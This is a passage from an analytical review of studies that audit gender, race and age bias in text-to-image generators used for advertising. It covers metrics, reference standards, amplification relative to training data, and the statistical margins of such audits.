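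GPT-4o, a multimodal language model, labelled eight attributes of every picture. Four were the same for all objects: the colour of the product, the colour of the background, and whether each had text on it. GPT-4o chose the other four for each generator and object after seeing 20 sample pictures without their prompts. For cars, these included body type and headlights. A team member who had not worked on the labelling checked 1,040 labels and agreed with 92.3% of them.

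Choi and colleagues calculated three scores and averaged each over the attributes:

| Score | What it compares | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base vs. Demographic Divergence (BDS) | pictures for one group with neutral pictures | same mix | no overlap |
| Cross-Demographic Disparity (CDS) | pictures for different groups | same mix | no overlap |
| Visual Attribute Concentration (VAC) | pictures from one prompt with one another | values evenly spread | all 20 alike |

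The first two scores use the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the total variation distance. Both run from 0 to 1, and *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), an audit of generated faces, uses both. To calculate the divergence, one averages the two distributions P and Q into a third, M, and measures how far each lies from it:

JS = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

The bicycles score 0.32 on this measure and 0.52 on total variation, so numbers from the two measures are not comparable. VAC divides the entropy of the labels (how varied they are) by the highest possible entropy, then subtracts the result from 1. It would be 0.07 for the women's bicycles and 0.32 for the men's. The men's bicycles are more uniform, although the pink ones are more noticeable.

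Gender produced the largest gaps between groups. Averaged over all objects, the CDS for colour was 0.73 for gender, 0.64 for ethnicity and 0.45 for age. For gender, the body type of cars and the rim of cups both reached the maximum CDS of 1. Cars were mostly sedans for men and compact cars or hatchbacks for women. Each maximum score comes from a single generator, because GPT-4o had picked slightly different attributes for the other generators.

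Some generators reflected the audience very literally in the product. GPT Image-1 put "Black is Beautiful" on cups and "Latinx Time" on clocks, while Qwen-Image put an old person's face on cups for the elderly. Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro produced menstrual cups when prompted for a "cup for women".

Choi and colleagues also counted 852 cases, or 26.6%, in which all 20 pictures shared the same value of an attribute. For example, all of Flux's laptops for women were rose gold, and all of its sofas for men were charcoal grey. They describe the percentage as a share of the combinations of generator, object and group, but it is only correct for a total of 3,200, which is 400 prompts times eight attributes. That total includes the neutral prompts and attributes such as the presence of text, so some of the 852 cases may be sets of pictures that all lack text, such as 20 pictures of plain toasters.

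Variety isn't always a good sign either. Stable Diffusion XL and Imagen 4 had the lowest concentration scores, meaning the most varied pictures, but 56.4% of Stable Diffusion XL's pictures and 22.2% of Imagen 4's broke the instructions by including people or several products.

### What the neutral prompt adds

Comparing women's and men's products shows how much they differ, and comparing each with products from a neutral prompt shows which one differs from the generator's default. Every cup that Qwen-Image made from the neutral prompt had a plain rim, while every cup for women had a gold one. With Flux's toasters, the men's version differed from the default. The neutral toasters were all silver, while 85% of those for men were black.

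The table gives each group's average distance from the neutral pictures, and the number of cases, out of 40 combinations of generator and object, in which the shift was too large to put down to chance:

| Audience | Average BDS | Significant shifts (of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Elderly | 0.302 | 31 |
| Women | 0.295 | 32 |
| Latinx | 0.291 | 36 |
| Black | 0.284 | 35 |
| Young adults | 0.270 | 29 |
| Asian | 0.269 | 27 |
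| Men | 0.266 | 28 |
| White | 0.234 | 31 |
| Middle-aged | 0.222 | 20 |

To check whether a shift could be due to chance, Choi and colleagues mixed the neutral pictures with those for one group, split them at random into two new sets and recalculated the score, repeating this 10,000 times. They called a shift significant if fewer than 1% of the random splits gave a score that high. Stable Diffusion XL scored around 0.2 for every group, but only 18 of its 72 shifts were significant. With 20 pictures per prompt and a generator whose pictures vary this much, a score of 0.2 can be mostly due to chance.

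Choi and colleagues conclude that neutral prompts produce designs closest to those for middle-aged and White people, and that these groups are probably the generators' hidden default. The evidence for this is weaker than the ranking suggests, because a low difference score can also mean that the generator has no strong association with a word such as "middle-aged", so the word has little effect. Adding "for White people" to the prompt also significantly changed the product in 31 of 40 cases, more often than adding "for men" did. Qwen-Image, for example, turned silver cars white. The neutral design was closer to the men's than to the women's in four of the five generators, all except Flux.

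*Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) found a similar asymmetry in pictures of people. Changing the gender in the prompt also changed the objects around the person, and food was more common in the feminine versions. The objects in gender-neutral pictures resembled those in the masculine versions more than those in the feminine versions.

In a follow-up with cars and sofas, adding "avoiding stereotypical styles" to the prompts reduced the gap between groups by about 31% on average. Flux's pictures also became more varied. Those from GPT Image-1 and Qwen-Image tended to converge on a new standard design, although the overall change in concentration was not statistically significant. An audit that measured only the gap between groups would have missed this difference between the models.

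### Portraits of men and women

When the picture shows a person, pose and expression can differ as well as objects. In *Gender bias in text-to-image generative artificial intelligence*, Weinmann, Messingschlager and Appel (2026) generated 1,344 portraits with DALL·E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stable Diffusion XL. The prompt left gender open for 576 of them. They measured pose in the other 768, half generated from the prompt "color portrait photograph of a man" and half from the same prompt with "woman".

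The researchers measured how much of the picture the face fills, how strongly the mouth curves and how far the head tilts sideways. Earlier research had linked a face that fills little of the picture, a broad smile and a tilted head to low status or low dominance.

| | Men | Women | Where the gap appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face as share of picture | 13% | 10% | DALL·E, Midjourney |
| Curve of the mouth (smiling faces) | 14.0° | 16.6° | DALL·E, Stable Diffusion |
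| Sideways tilt of the head | 5.6° | 7.7° | DALL·E, and slightly in Stable Diffusion |

The team had planned to count how many people smiled, but measured the strength of the smiles instead because a count would have shown almost no gender difference within any of the three generators. Everyone in DALL·E's pictures smiled, as did 97% of the people in Stable Diffusion's, while Midjourney produced only two smiles in total. *The Digital Mirror* (2025), which used DALL·E 3 and Ideogram, did find a large gap by counting, with 72.9% of the women smiling and 29.5% of the men. But its 192 women and 410 men were not matched, so if more of the women appeared in caring jobs, the jobs could account for some of the gap.

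### The same job, done by a man or a woman

*Strike a POSE* (Chakraborty, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of pictures showing a woman and a man in the same job. The prompt for the first was "A realistic photograph of a woman working as" one of 20 occupations, from electrician to hairdresser, and the prompt for the second replaced "woman" with "man". Both pictures in a pair started from the same noise. The team tested four open generators: Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and PixArt-Σ.

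Weinmann and colleagues chose their three features in advance. Chakraborty and colleagues wanted to find features nobody had thought of, so they had Gemini 3.5 Flash describe each person's activity, gaze, clothing, objects and other details, and told it never to mention gender. Software grouped the phrases into 533 to 599 concepts per generator. The team fixed this list before comparing men with women, so the gaps it found could not influence which concepts were included.

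In all four generators, the men more often worked and looked down at their task, while the women more often posed or stood idle. The men held the hose, the mop or the gavel. On a combined score for posture, gaze, activity and objects, the gap between men and women ranged from 0.42 standard deviations in Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.83 in PixArt-Σ. Between independent pictures of the same gender, the gap was 0.00, so chance does not explain the gender gap.

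The women also looked younger than the men in 79 of the 80 combinations of generator and occupation, although no prompt mentioned age. The average gap ranged from 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the generator. In PixArt-Σ's pictures of janitors, it was 23.7 years.

The direction of these gaps is better established than their size. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered the same questions about 800 of the pictures, every main gap was in the same direction as with Gemini. But the gap in performing a task was 19 percentage points using Claude's answers and 6 using Gemini's, and no human labelled any pictures. The occupations with the largest gaps also differed between generators, so a result for one generator does not reliably predict the result for another.

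An average can hide bias because differences in opposite directions cancel out. Fair Diffusion, an existing method for correcting bias, cut the combined score of Stable Diffusion 2.0 to 0.02, but the sum of the absolute differences on individual concepts grew to 129% of its original size because some differences had reversed. In one pair, for example, the woman now mopped while the man stood by. Total variation distance would have detected this because it ignores direction.

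Finished campaigns also show mixed results. In *Breaking Gender Stereotypes?*, Shirley and Silchenko (2025) coded the poses in fashion campaigns made with AI, using categories inspired by sociologist Erving Goffman's work on gender in advertising. The virtual models were fully clothed, came from various ethnic groups and stood in confident, independent postures, but subtler gender stereotypes remained. Because brands choose what they publish, these results reflect the whole production process and cannot be attributed to the generator alone.

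### Photos, storyboards and comics

Another way to hold the scene fixed is to put both people in the same picture and see who gets which role. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (Park, Min and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as one about a grandson and a grandfather booking a taxi on a phone, in which "one" struggles with the app. The generated image can show either of them struggling or leave it unclear. The team took 70 such prompts in English and 70 in Korean from BBG, an existing benchmark for bias in text generation. The prompts cover age, gender, nationality and four other categories, and the team requested each as a photo, a storyboard and a four-panel comic.

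Human annotators labelled each result as biased (the grandfather struggles), counter-biased (the grandson does) or neutral. These are the averages for the four proprietary generators, two from OpenAI and two from Google:

| | Photo | Storyboard | Comic |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: biased | 21% | 34% | 42% |
| English: counter-biased | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| English: neutral | 66% | 36% | 17% |
| Korean: biased | 32% | 40% | 46% |
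| Korean: counter-biased | 9% | 21% | 34% |
| Korean: neutral | 59% | 39% | 19% |

Comics contain more stereotypes than photos mainly because they more often assign the stereotyped role to one person. A photo can show two people looking at a phone, whereas a comic needs someone to struggle. Park and colleagues conclude that storytelling formats amplify stereotypes, since the biased share doubles from English photos to English comics, but the counter-biased share triples. Among the pictures that assigned the role, the biased share fell from 61% in photos to 51% in comics, so in English comics the generators followed the stereotype about as often as they reversed it.

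The bias is stronger with Korean prompts, where 78% of the photos that assigned the role followed the stereotype. Language may not be the only reason, because the Korean prompts also change the content. The taxi scene, for instance, replaces Walmart and Uber with the Korean chain Emart and Kakao Taxi. Two open generators, FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion XL, were neutral in about 94% of cases, largely because they failed to depict the situation at all.

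The stories also differed in ways that these labels don't capture. When a truck driver let down a church fundraiser, the pictures showed him as confused and incompetent, but when an optometrist did, they showed a heavy workload. Advertisers who plan a video from a generated storyboard could end up with such explanations in it without asking for them.

### Real preferences and stereotypes

A generator that draws pink bicycles for women may reflect a real difference in what women and men buy. Choi and colleagues accept that preferences can differ between groups and object only to exaggerating those differences. Similarly, *The Face of Persuasion* points out that an advertisement for a Japanese audience may work better if it includes an Asian person or Japanese symbols. A generator that ignored the audience altogether would be of little use to an advertiser.

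Sales figures can help separate preference from exaggeration. If 15% of the bicycles women buy are pink, a generator that makes 40% of women's bicycles pink exaggerates by 25 percentage points. Choi and colleagues had no such figures, but preference alone could hardly explain their most uniform results. Even if 60% of women preferred rose gold laptops, a generator that followed this preference would make 20 out of 20 laptops rose gold less than once in 25,000 attempts.

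The bicycle maker can reasonably show the most popular colour in a single advertisement. But if thousands of advertisers use the same generator and it always picks that colour, all women are shown a colour that only 60% of them prefer. Sales figures are not a neutral standard either, because people can only buy what companies offer, and past advertising has influenced what they want.

Researchers can avoid part of this dispute by giving the generator a photograph of a real product, as Google Ads allows. The bicycle's colour then stays the same, and only the people and the scene can differ. SODA's results suggest that much would remain to measure, since the style of the room around a sofa differed between men and women almost as much as the sofa's arms did (0.62 and 0.64).

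Preferences explain even less when the prompt states what the person is doing. Women who work as firefighters use hoses, so no fact about consumers justifies a picture in which only the man holds one. Chakraborty and colleagues subtracted the gap in plain portraits, whose prompts name no job, from the gap in pictures of people at work. The differences in posture and activity appeared only once the prompt named a job, and they tended to be larger in jobs with few women. The age gap already appeared in the plain portraits, so real age differences between men and women in the same profession cannot fully explain it.

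Some differences are hard to classify as either helpful or stereotyped. GPT Image-1 put large keys on 75% of the laptops it generated for elderly people. Large keys could help a person with poor eyesight, but they could also reflect a belief that old people are frail. To decide between the two, a researcher would have to ask older buyers which keyboard they want.

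## Whom do generators depict when the prompt names no one?

In *The Face of Persuasion*, Aysan Aghazadeh and Adriana Kovashka prompted generators with the messages of real advertisements. The messages come from PittAd, the collection that AlDahoul and colleagues also analysed, and take the form "I should [action] because [reason]". The message of a beer advertisement might be "I should drink this beer because it is as light as a feather". Each open prompt asked for an advertisement image that conveys such a message, without describing any people.

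The researchers used three generators, DALL·E 3, Flux and AuraFlow. They then ran DeepFace, a program that estimates gender and race from faces, on the real and the generated advertisements. In an extra run, the language model Llama 3 expanded each message into a detailed description before AuraFlow received it. The table gives men as a percentage of the people depicted, for all topics together and for six of them:

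| Topic | Real | Flux | DALL·E 3 | AuraFlow | AuraFlow with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 64.0 | 59.1 | 75.0 | 84.5 | 62.2 |
| Cars | 50 | 100 | 75 | 86 | 70 |
| Clothing | 42 | 38 | 63 | 66 | 52 |
| Beauty | 35 | 33 | 58 | 49 | 39 |
| Soda | 62 | 67 | 27 | 86 | 56 |
| Media and arts | 77 | 0 | 60 | 100 | 71 |
| Human rights | 72 | 92 | 0 | 88 | 65 |

Men were the majority overall in every set, but the gender balance varied by product. Real car advertisements showed equal numbers of men and women, while car advertisements in all the generated sets showed mostly men. In beauty and clothing, women outnumbered men in the real advertisements and in Flux's, but not in DALL·E 3's.

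The figures for single topics need caution because some seem to describe very few people. Aghazadeh and Kovashka don't give the counts, but eight people would produce exactly the figures for AuraFlow's human rights advertisements, which were 87.5% men, and 63% White, 25% Black and 13% Middle Eastern. For the same topic, DALL·E 3's share of men is 0%, but so is its share of every racial group in the table, which suggests that DeepFace found no people rather than only women. Flux's 100% men for cars could also be based on a few drivers.

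Race varied too. White people made up 73% of those in the real advertisements, 70% in AuraFlow's, 60% in DALL·E 3's and 56% in Flux's. Fewer White people did not mean more Black people, whose share was 13% in the real advertisements and 2% in DALL·E 3's. (The same paper also has AI models judge how persuasive the people in an advertisement are, and tests prompts that target a country.)

### When a language model expands the prompt

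When AuraFlow was given descriptions written by Llama 3, the share of men in its advertisements fell from 84.5% to 62.2%, and the share of White people fell from 70% to 43%. The generator was the same, so the change came from the text. If Llama's description included "a young woman laughs on a beach", it had already specified the person's gender and age before AuraFlow generated the image. The "Refine" button in Google Ads could have a similar effect on an advertiser's prompt.

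Expanding a prompt can also increase bias. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, Park, An and colleagues (2025) tested eight generators on 1,024 prompts at four levels of detail, from "A botanist" to a long description written by the language model Qwen2.5. They measured how far the people depicted departed from an equal split by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance, leaving out any trait that the prompt specified. More detailed prompts produced more skewed pictures. Even one added trait affected the others. "A female civil engineer", for instance, often produced a white woman with blonde hair.

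The two results are compatible. AuraFlow's default was so heavily male that almost any other way of choosing whom to depict would have brought it closer to gender balance. A score that combines four traits can also rise while the gender gap shrinks. In addition, the two results came from different language models and generators.

Some newer generators contain a language model that processes every prompt according to a hidden instruction called a system prompt. In *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, the four generators of this kind produced more skewed pictures than the other four. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because the two groups also differ in training data and design. A test within single models is more convincing. When Park, An and colleagues removed the system prompt, the model's internal representation of neutral prompts became less strongly associated with either gender. Their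 proposed remedy, FairPro, has the language model write a new instruction for each prompt, which is meant to vary only the traits the user left open. It reduced the skew, and Qwen-Image's score on a general test of prompt-following barely changed (0.877 before, 0.874 after).

### Parity gap and amplification gap

Whether Flux shows too many men depends on the reference distribution. Two simple subtractions express the difference:

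parity gap = group's share of the output − equal share

amplification gap = group's share of the output − group's share of a real population

With two genders, the equal share is 50%. If existing advertisements serve as the real population, the gaps for men are as follows (in percentage points, calculated before rounding):

| | Men | Parity gap | Gap to real advertisements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real advertisements | 64.0% | +14.0 | 0 |
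| Flux | 59.1% | +9.1 | −4.9 |
| DALL·E 3 | 75.0% | +25.0 | +11.0 |
| AuraFlow | 84.5% | +34.5 | +20.4 |
| AuraFlow with Llama 3 | 62.2% | +12.2 | −1.8 |

Flux shows 9.1 points more men than an equal split, but 4.9 points fewer than the real advertisements in PittAd. A company whose advertisements resemble PittAd's would make them slightly more balanced by replacing its photographers with Flux, but much less balanced by using AuraFlow with unexpanded prompts.

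### Which standard suits an advertisement?

*Who Should Be Generated?* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with text. The researchers asked six language models to invent a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each. The share of characters who were women ranged from 77% to 100%, depending on the model. Women hold 33.0% of such jobs and make up 49.8% of US residents, so even the lowest share was 44 points above women's share of the jobs and 27 points above their share of the population. The paper distinguishes a reference, which describes the makeup of a population, from a target, which describes what the output should look like.

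Using equal shares as the reference requires no data and doesn't carry over past discrimination. But it ignores context. Advertisements for prostate screening, for example, should not show women as half of the patients. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (2025) gives the example of an athlete at the 2022 FIFA World Cup. Because this was a men's tournament, a metric should not penalise a generator for showing no women. The paper therefore lets the reference depend on the prompt.

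When an advertisement shows people at work, workforce statistics can serve as the reference and can show whether a generator makes a profession look more segregated than it is. Zheng and colleagues object to using them by default, because an image of an invented chief executive isn't a guess about what any real one looks like, and because today's workforce reflects unequal access to education, promotion and hiring. Matching the workforce makes sense for a simulation of the labour market but needs a separate justification elsewhere. For general prompts about a country, they prefer the resident population, though they accept that a targeted audience may call for a different one.

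In advertising, the obvious benchmark is the product's customers. If 70% of a moisturiser's buyers are women, a company can reasonably show women in 70% of its pictures. But buyers and users may be different people, as with razors bought as gifts, and a toolmaker that wants more female customers has no reason to copy its current customer mix. Customer data are also usually private, so outside auditors can rarely use them.

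Comparing generated advertisements with existing ones shows what would change if companies switched to a generator. But existing advertisements are a low standard, because human-made advertising contains stereotypes too. PittAd is also a narrow sample, since a model assigned 10,335 of its 13,172 images (78%) to the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada or Australia, and the collection contains no television advertising.

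Many traits have no reliable real-world figure to compare generated images against. *OASIS Uncovers* (2025) defines a stereotype as a departure from real-world proportions and uses census data where it can. For features without statistics, it assumes that half of the people who could have them do. For example, if half of Mexican men have a moustache, the expected share for all Mexicans is about 25.5%. A generator that showed moustaches on 40% of Mexicans would exceed this assumed share, but not necessarily the real one.

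It helps if auditors publish each group's share of the people depicted as well as the gap from a benchmark. Readers can then compare the share with a benchmark of their own, such as an advertiser's customer base or the 50 percent a critic might prefer.

### Comparing a generator with its training pictures

The output can also be compared with the pictures the generator was trained on. If 25% of the engineers in the training pictures are women but only 10% of those in the output are, the generator appears to have exaggerated the imbalance. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) found that much of this apparent exaggeration comes from an unfair comparison.

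They generated pictures of 62 occupations with Stable Diffusion, using four wordings and 500 pictures for each. For comparison, they searched the model's training data for captions that mention the same occupations. Their measure of amplification is the change in distance from an equal split:

amplification = |% women in output − 50| − |% women in training pictures − 50|

For the engineers, this gives 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over the occupations was 12.57 points, excluding those whose majority gender differed between the training pictures and the output.

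Captions often mention gender, especially when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions for pictures of female mechanics stated the gender, but only 30% of those for male mechanics did. A prompt that doesn't state a gender resembles the captions that leave it out, and the pictures with those captions show more men. Among engineers, women made up 40% of the pictures whose captions stated a gender and 10% of the rest. They also made up 10% of the engineers the generator produced when the prompt didn't state a gender.

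Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer step by step:

| Training captions in the comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that mention the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions that don't state a gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions that don't state a gender | 4.35 |

Using the training captions themselves as prompts reduced amplification to only 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification, because many of those captions state the gender and the generator follows them. Among the captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points.

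Later work supports the link to training data but doesn't settle how much generators exaggerate its imbalances. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the gender of nearly 200 million people in a large training collection. They then used two early versions of Stable Diffusion to generate 100 pictures each for thousands of social categories, such as sailor or homeowner. The share of women in a category's training pictures explained about 64% of the variation in the share of women in the generated ones. The researchers attribute the rest to indirect or nonlinear effects of the data, or to amplification by the model. A high figure doesn't rule out amplification, because the data would still perfectly predict the output of a generator that doubled every imbalance.

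Changes made to a generator after its original training can also shift whom it depicts by default. *DefaultShift* tested sped-up generators on 32 occupations. Turbo increased the measured gender bias by 0.070 (interval 0.035 to 0.113), two others left it almost unchanged, and a fourth reduced it slightly.

Whether the captions or the model caused the imbalance matters most to developers who want to know what to fix. A viewer who sees ten male engineers in a row sees the same advertisements either way.

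### Thirteen generators and 75 professions

Most audits of default depiction use professions, for which workforce statistics are available. Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, tested 13 commercial generators in July 2025 for Aymara, a company whose software wrote the prompts and labelled the pictures. The 75 prompts each described a person at work without stating a gender. A third of them concerned professions that people associate with men, a third professions that people associate with women, and a third neither. Each generator made one picture per prompt, which came to 965 after ten refusals. The table shows the percentage of men:

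| Professions | US workforce | All 13 generators | Runway Gen-4 | Amazon Nova Canvas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated with men | 81.1 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 64.0 |
| Associated with neither | 49.8 | 68.3 | 40.0 | 44.0 |
| Associated with women | 17.0 | 22.5 | 4.0 | 37.5 |
| All | 49.3 | 61.0 | 46.7 | 48.6 |

Gen-4 and Nova Canvas both depict close to equal shares of men and women overall. The overall shares don't show that Gen-4 depicts almost only men in one group of professions and almost only women in another, while Nova Canvas mixes them in both. An advertiser who shows nurses and builders would therefore get very different campaigns from the two.

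Contreras concludes that generators amplify real gender imbalances. The figures support this for professions associated with men, where the share of men in the output exceeds their share of the workforce by 11.9 points. For professions associated with women, the paper's text reports that generators produced 5.6 points *fewer* men than the workforce data show, but the averages show about 5.5 points *more*. By those averages, the generators slightly understated the dominance of women in these professions. Together with the 68.3% in the middle group, this suggests a general tilt towards men on top of the stereotypes about each job.

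Nova Canvas received the best fairness score, which depends on how close the share of men is to 50% in each of the three groups of professions. It was also the only generator without a statistically significant difference between the two stereotyped groups. The difference was 26.5 points, but with about 25 pictures in each group, the data are compatible with anything from zero to more than 50. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that Nova Canvas treats the two groups alike. It is still clearly less stereotyped than Gen-4, whose difference was 92 points.

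Advertisements more often show people doing everyday things than working in a named profession. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tested such scenes using 3,217 gender-neutral prompts, 200 pictures per prompt and five generators. They had 2.29 million pictures after removing those with no people or with both men and women. Women appeared mainly in scenes of care and human contact, while men appeared mainly in technical or physical work. Household scenes followed traditional gender roles. Women were also underrepresented in financial activities, which matters for banks and insurers that advertise with generated pictures.

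### Four versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested whether Stable Diffusion became less biased across four versions from 2022 to 2024. Their results therefore describe older open models, not the leading generators of 2026. For each of 20 occupations, they used five wordings, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse", and made 20 pictures per wording with each version, giving 100 pictures per occupation and version and 8,000 in total.

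DeepFace classified 76.4% of the people as men. In the ten occupations where men have historically been the majority, the figures imply that about 95% were men. Even in the ten historically female occupations, such as hair stylist and librarian, 57.6% were men.

| Version | Men | Average distance from 50% | Average amplification gap for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 points | −27.1 points |
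| 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 points | −27.6 points |
| XL | 81.0% | 32.5 points | −31.2 points |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 points | −20.4 points |

The title is only partly right. Version 3 Medium matches the real workforce clearly better than version 1.5 does, but it is no closer to equal shares of men and women. It shows more women in historically female jobs, where the share of men fell to 45.2%, while historically male jobs remain about 95% male. This change also makes the output fit gender stereotypes more closely.

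A negative amplification gap doesn't always mean that a stereotype has become stronger. In the United States, 92% of hair stylists are women, but only 31% of the hair stylists depicted by version XL were. The gap is −61 points, one of the largest in the study, yet a stronger stereotype that hair stylists are women would have produced a share above 92%. The formula of Seshadri and colleagues would give an amplification of |31 − 50| − |92 − 50| = −23 points, because the output is closer to an equal split than the profession is. Readers need both percentages to see that the majority changed from women to men. Seshadri and colleagues excluded such cases because the result of their formula doesn't show this change.

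The size of the gap also depends on which workforce figure is used for comparison. "Cleaner" could mean a janitor (about 29% women in the United States) or a housekeeper (about 89%), and Gupta and Brown used a weighted average of 46%. The four versions showed between 8% and 20% women, so they underrepresented women by any of these figures. But for a version that showed 20%, the gap could be anywhere between 9 and 69 points.

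### Two generators with opposite defaults

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, left out professions altogether. In January 2026, he asked OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for "a person, photorealistic" and three near-synonyms. Each generator made 400 pictures per wording, for 3,200 in total. DeepFace classified this percentage as men:

| Wording | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image |
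|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 | 13.5 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 | 10.2 |
| "a person" | 63.7 | 1.0 |
| "someone" | 27.5 | 0.5 |
| All four | 70.6 | 6.3 |

Google's model almost always produced a woman. OpenAI's usually produced a man, except when the prompt used "someone", which gave 72.5% women. Across all 3,200 pictures, 61.5% of the people are women, a moderate imbalance that doesn't reflect either model's results. The models were similar on race, with DeepFace classifying over 96% of all the people as White.

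Other generators also have opposite defaults. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* tested eight generators. When asked for neutral faces, four produced mostly men, while SANA and Hunyuan produced more than 80% women. An average over several generators is therefore weak evidence about the one an advertiser uses.

Balestri accessed both models through their commercial interfaces and treated them as black boxes, so the test cannot show whether the tendency to depict women comes from the image model or from another step in the production pipeline. It also cannot show why the models depict a woman for one word for a person and a man for another.

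### How exact is a percentage from 100 pictures?

Because generators work partly at random, a second batch of 100 pictures will rarely have the same share of men as the first. If the true share is p and the auditor makes n independent pictures, then the measured share falls within this distance of p about 95% of the time:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.5 and n = 100, the margin is 9.8 percentage points. An auditor who counts 55 men in 100 pictures can't tell whether the generator favours men. Sixteen of the 80 combinations of occupation and version in Gupta and Brown's study lie within 9.8 points of an equal split, and they treat these results as only indicative. The margin shrinks slowly, since halving it takes four times as many pictures:

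| Pictures | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|
| 20 | ±21.9 points |
| 100 | ±9.8 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 2,000 | ±2.2 points |

Very small samples easily produce extreme results. Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, made ten pictures per occupation with each of five generators. If a generator shows women in 20% of its pictures of software engineers, there is an 11% chance that ten pictures will contain none. A table entry of 0% is therefore poor evidence that a generator never shows women. However, ten pictures can be enough to detect a huge change. Grok-2 went from no women among its ten software engineers to ten out of ten when the prompt included instructions to show diverse people, so neither set was mixed.

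The formula covers only the generator's randomness for a fixed prompt. Auditors usually want to know whom a generator depicts across ordinary requests for a person, so the choice of wording adds a second source of uncertainty. Seshadri and colleagues found that "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. An audit that used only one of these prompts could report a bias toward men or toward women, depending on which it used, and generating more images from that prompt would not reduce this uncertainty.

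One way to account for this is to treat the wordings as a sample from all the ways in which people might phrase the request. The auditor calculates the share of men for each wording, measures how much these shares vary, and bases the margin on the number of wordings instead of the number of pictures:

margin = t × (standard deviation between wordings) / √(number of wordings)

The factor t replaces 1.96 and is larger when there are few wordings, because a few values give only a rough estimate of the variation. It is 2.78 for five wordings and 3.18 for four.

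In Gupta and Brown's data for version 3 Medium, the standard deviation between the five wordings averaged 13.3 points, which widens the margin for a typical occupation from ±9.8 points to about ±17. In Balestri's audit, GPT Image 1.5 produced 70.6% men. The usual formula, based on 1,600 pictures, gives a margin of 2.2 points, but a calculation based on the four wordings gives about 52, so the audit can't establish whether the generator favours men across ordinary requests. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the margin based on wordings is about 10 points, and women still clearly dominate. These calculations are rough because the wordings weren't chosen at random, but they show why 400 pictures for each of four wordings can be less informative than ten pictures for each of 160.

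Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer versions are more sensitive to wording, because the average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in version 1.5 to 13.3 in version 3 Medium. Some of this rise may be due to chance. With 20 pictures per wording, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of about 11 points when the true share of men is 50%, but only about 5 points when it is 95%. Version 3 Medium's results for the historically female occupations are closer to 50% on average than version 1.5's, so chance would make them vary more even if wording had no greater effect. Researchers would need more pictures per wording to separate the effect of wording from chance.

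Auditors can also search systematically for wordings that affect the output. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (2025) instructs a language model to write one-sentence prompts for a photo of a person without mentioning gender, and searches for those that expose a bias. This can reveal how skewed a generator's output can be, but not how often advertisers get such a result, because the search deliberately selects unusual prompts.

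### The newest generators

Several audits from autumn 2026 include newer models, but they measure something other than the share of men in pictures from open prompts. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) used 1,831 neutral prompts and had a model score how stereotyped each picture was on a scale from 0 to 5. The averages were 3.49 for GPT Image 2, 3.39 for Qwen-Image, 3.22 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.16 for Nano Banana 2. GPT Image 2 had the highest stereotype score even though 99.6% of its pictures matched the prompt.

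Nano Banana 2's lowest place is less certain than it looks because it returned no picture for 21.2% of the requests, mostly those about race, religion and professions. If the missing pictures had scored 5, its average would have been about 3.55, the highest of the four. When an audit ignores refusals, a generator can get a better result by avoiding the prompts on which it would have done worst.

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (Mucher, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compares race in the output of three generators with US census data. The team used 150 prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, and made 100 pictures for each. Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented White people the most. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo deviated most from the census overall but produced the widest range of skin tones, so its ranking depends on whether an auditor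 wants output to match the population or to be varied. Mucher and colleagues deliberately leave that choice to the institutions that use the audit.

Generators also tend to produce faces that people find more attractive than real ones. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) studied 27 generators, including GPT Image 2 and Midjourney v8, with prompts that specified traits such as sex, ethnicity or occupation but never mentioned attractiveness. In the study, 550 people in the United States rated attractiveness on a scale from 1 to 7. They gave photographs of real people an average of 3.10 and rated the faces from all 23 generators with enough pictures higher, by 0.34 to 2.06 points.

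Advertising has always favoured good-looking people, so ordinary photographs may be the wrong standard for judging the attractiveness of generated faces. When Alvero and colleagues used professional fashion models as the reference instead, the fashion models scored higher on average than the generated faces, but 37% of the generated women outscored the median fashion model. The software that produced these scores tended to rate faces from several recent generators less favourably than people did, so the true overlap with fashion models may be larger.

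## How are age brackets and regions tested?

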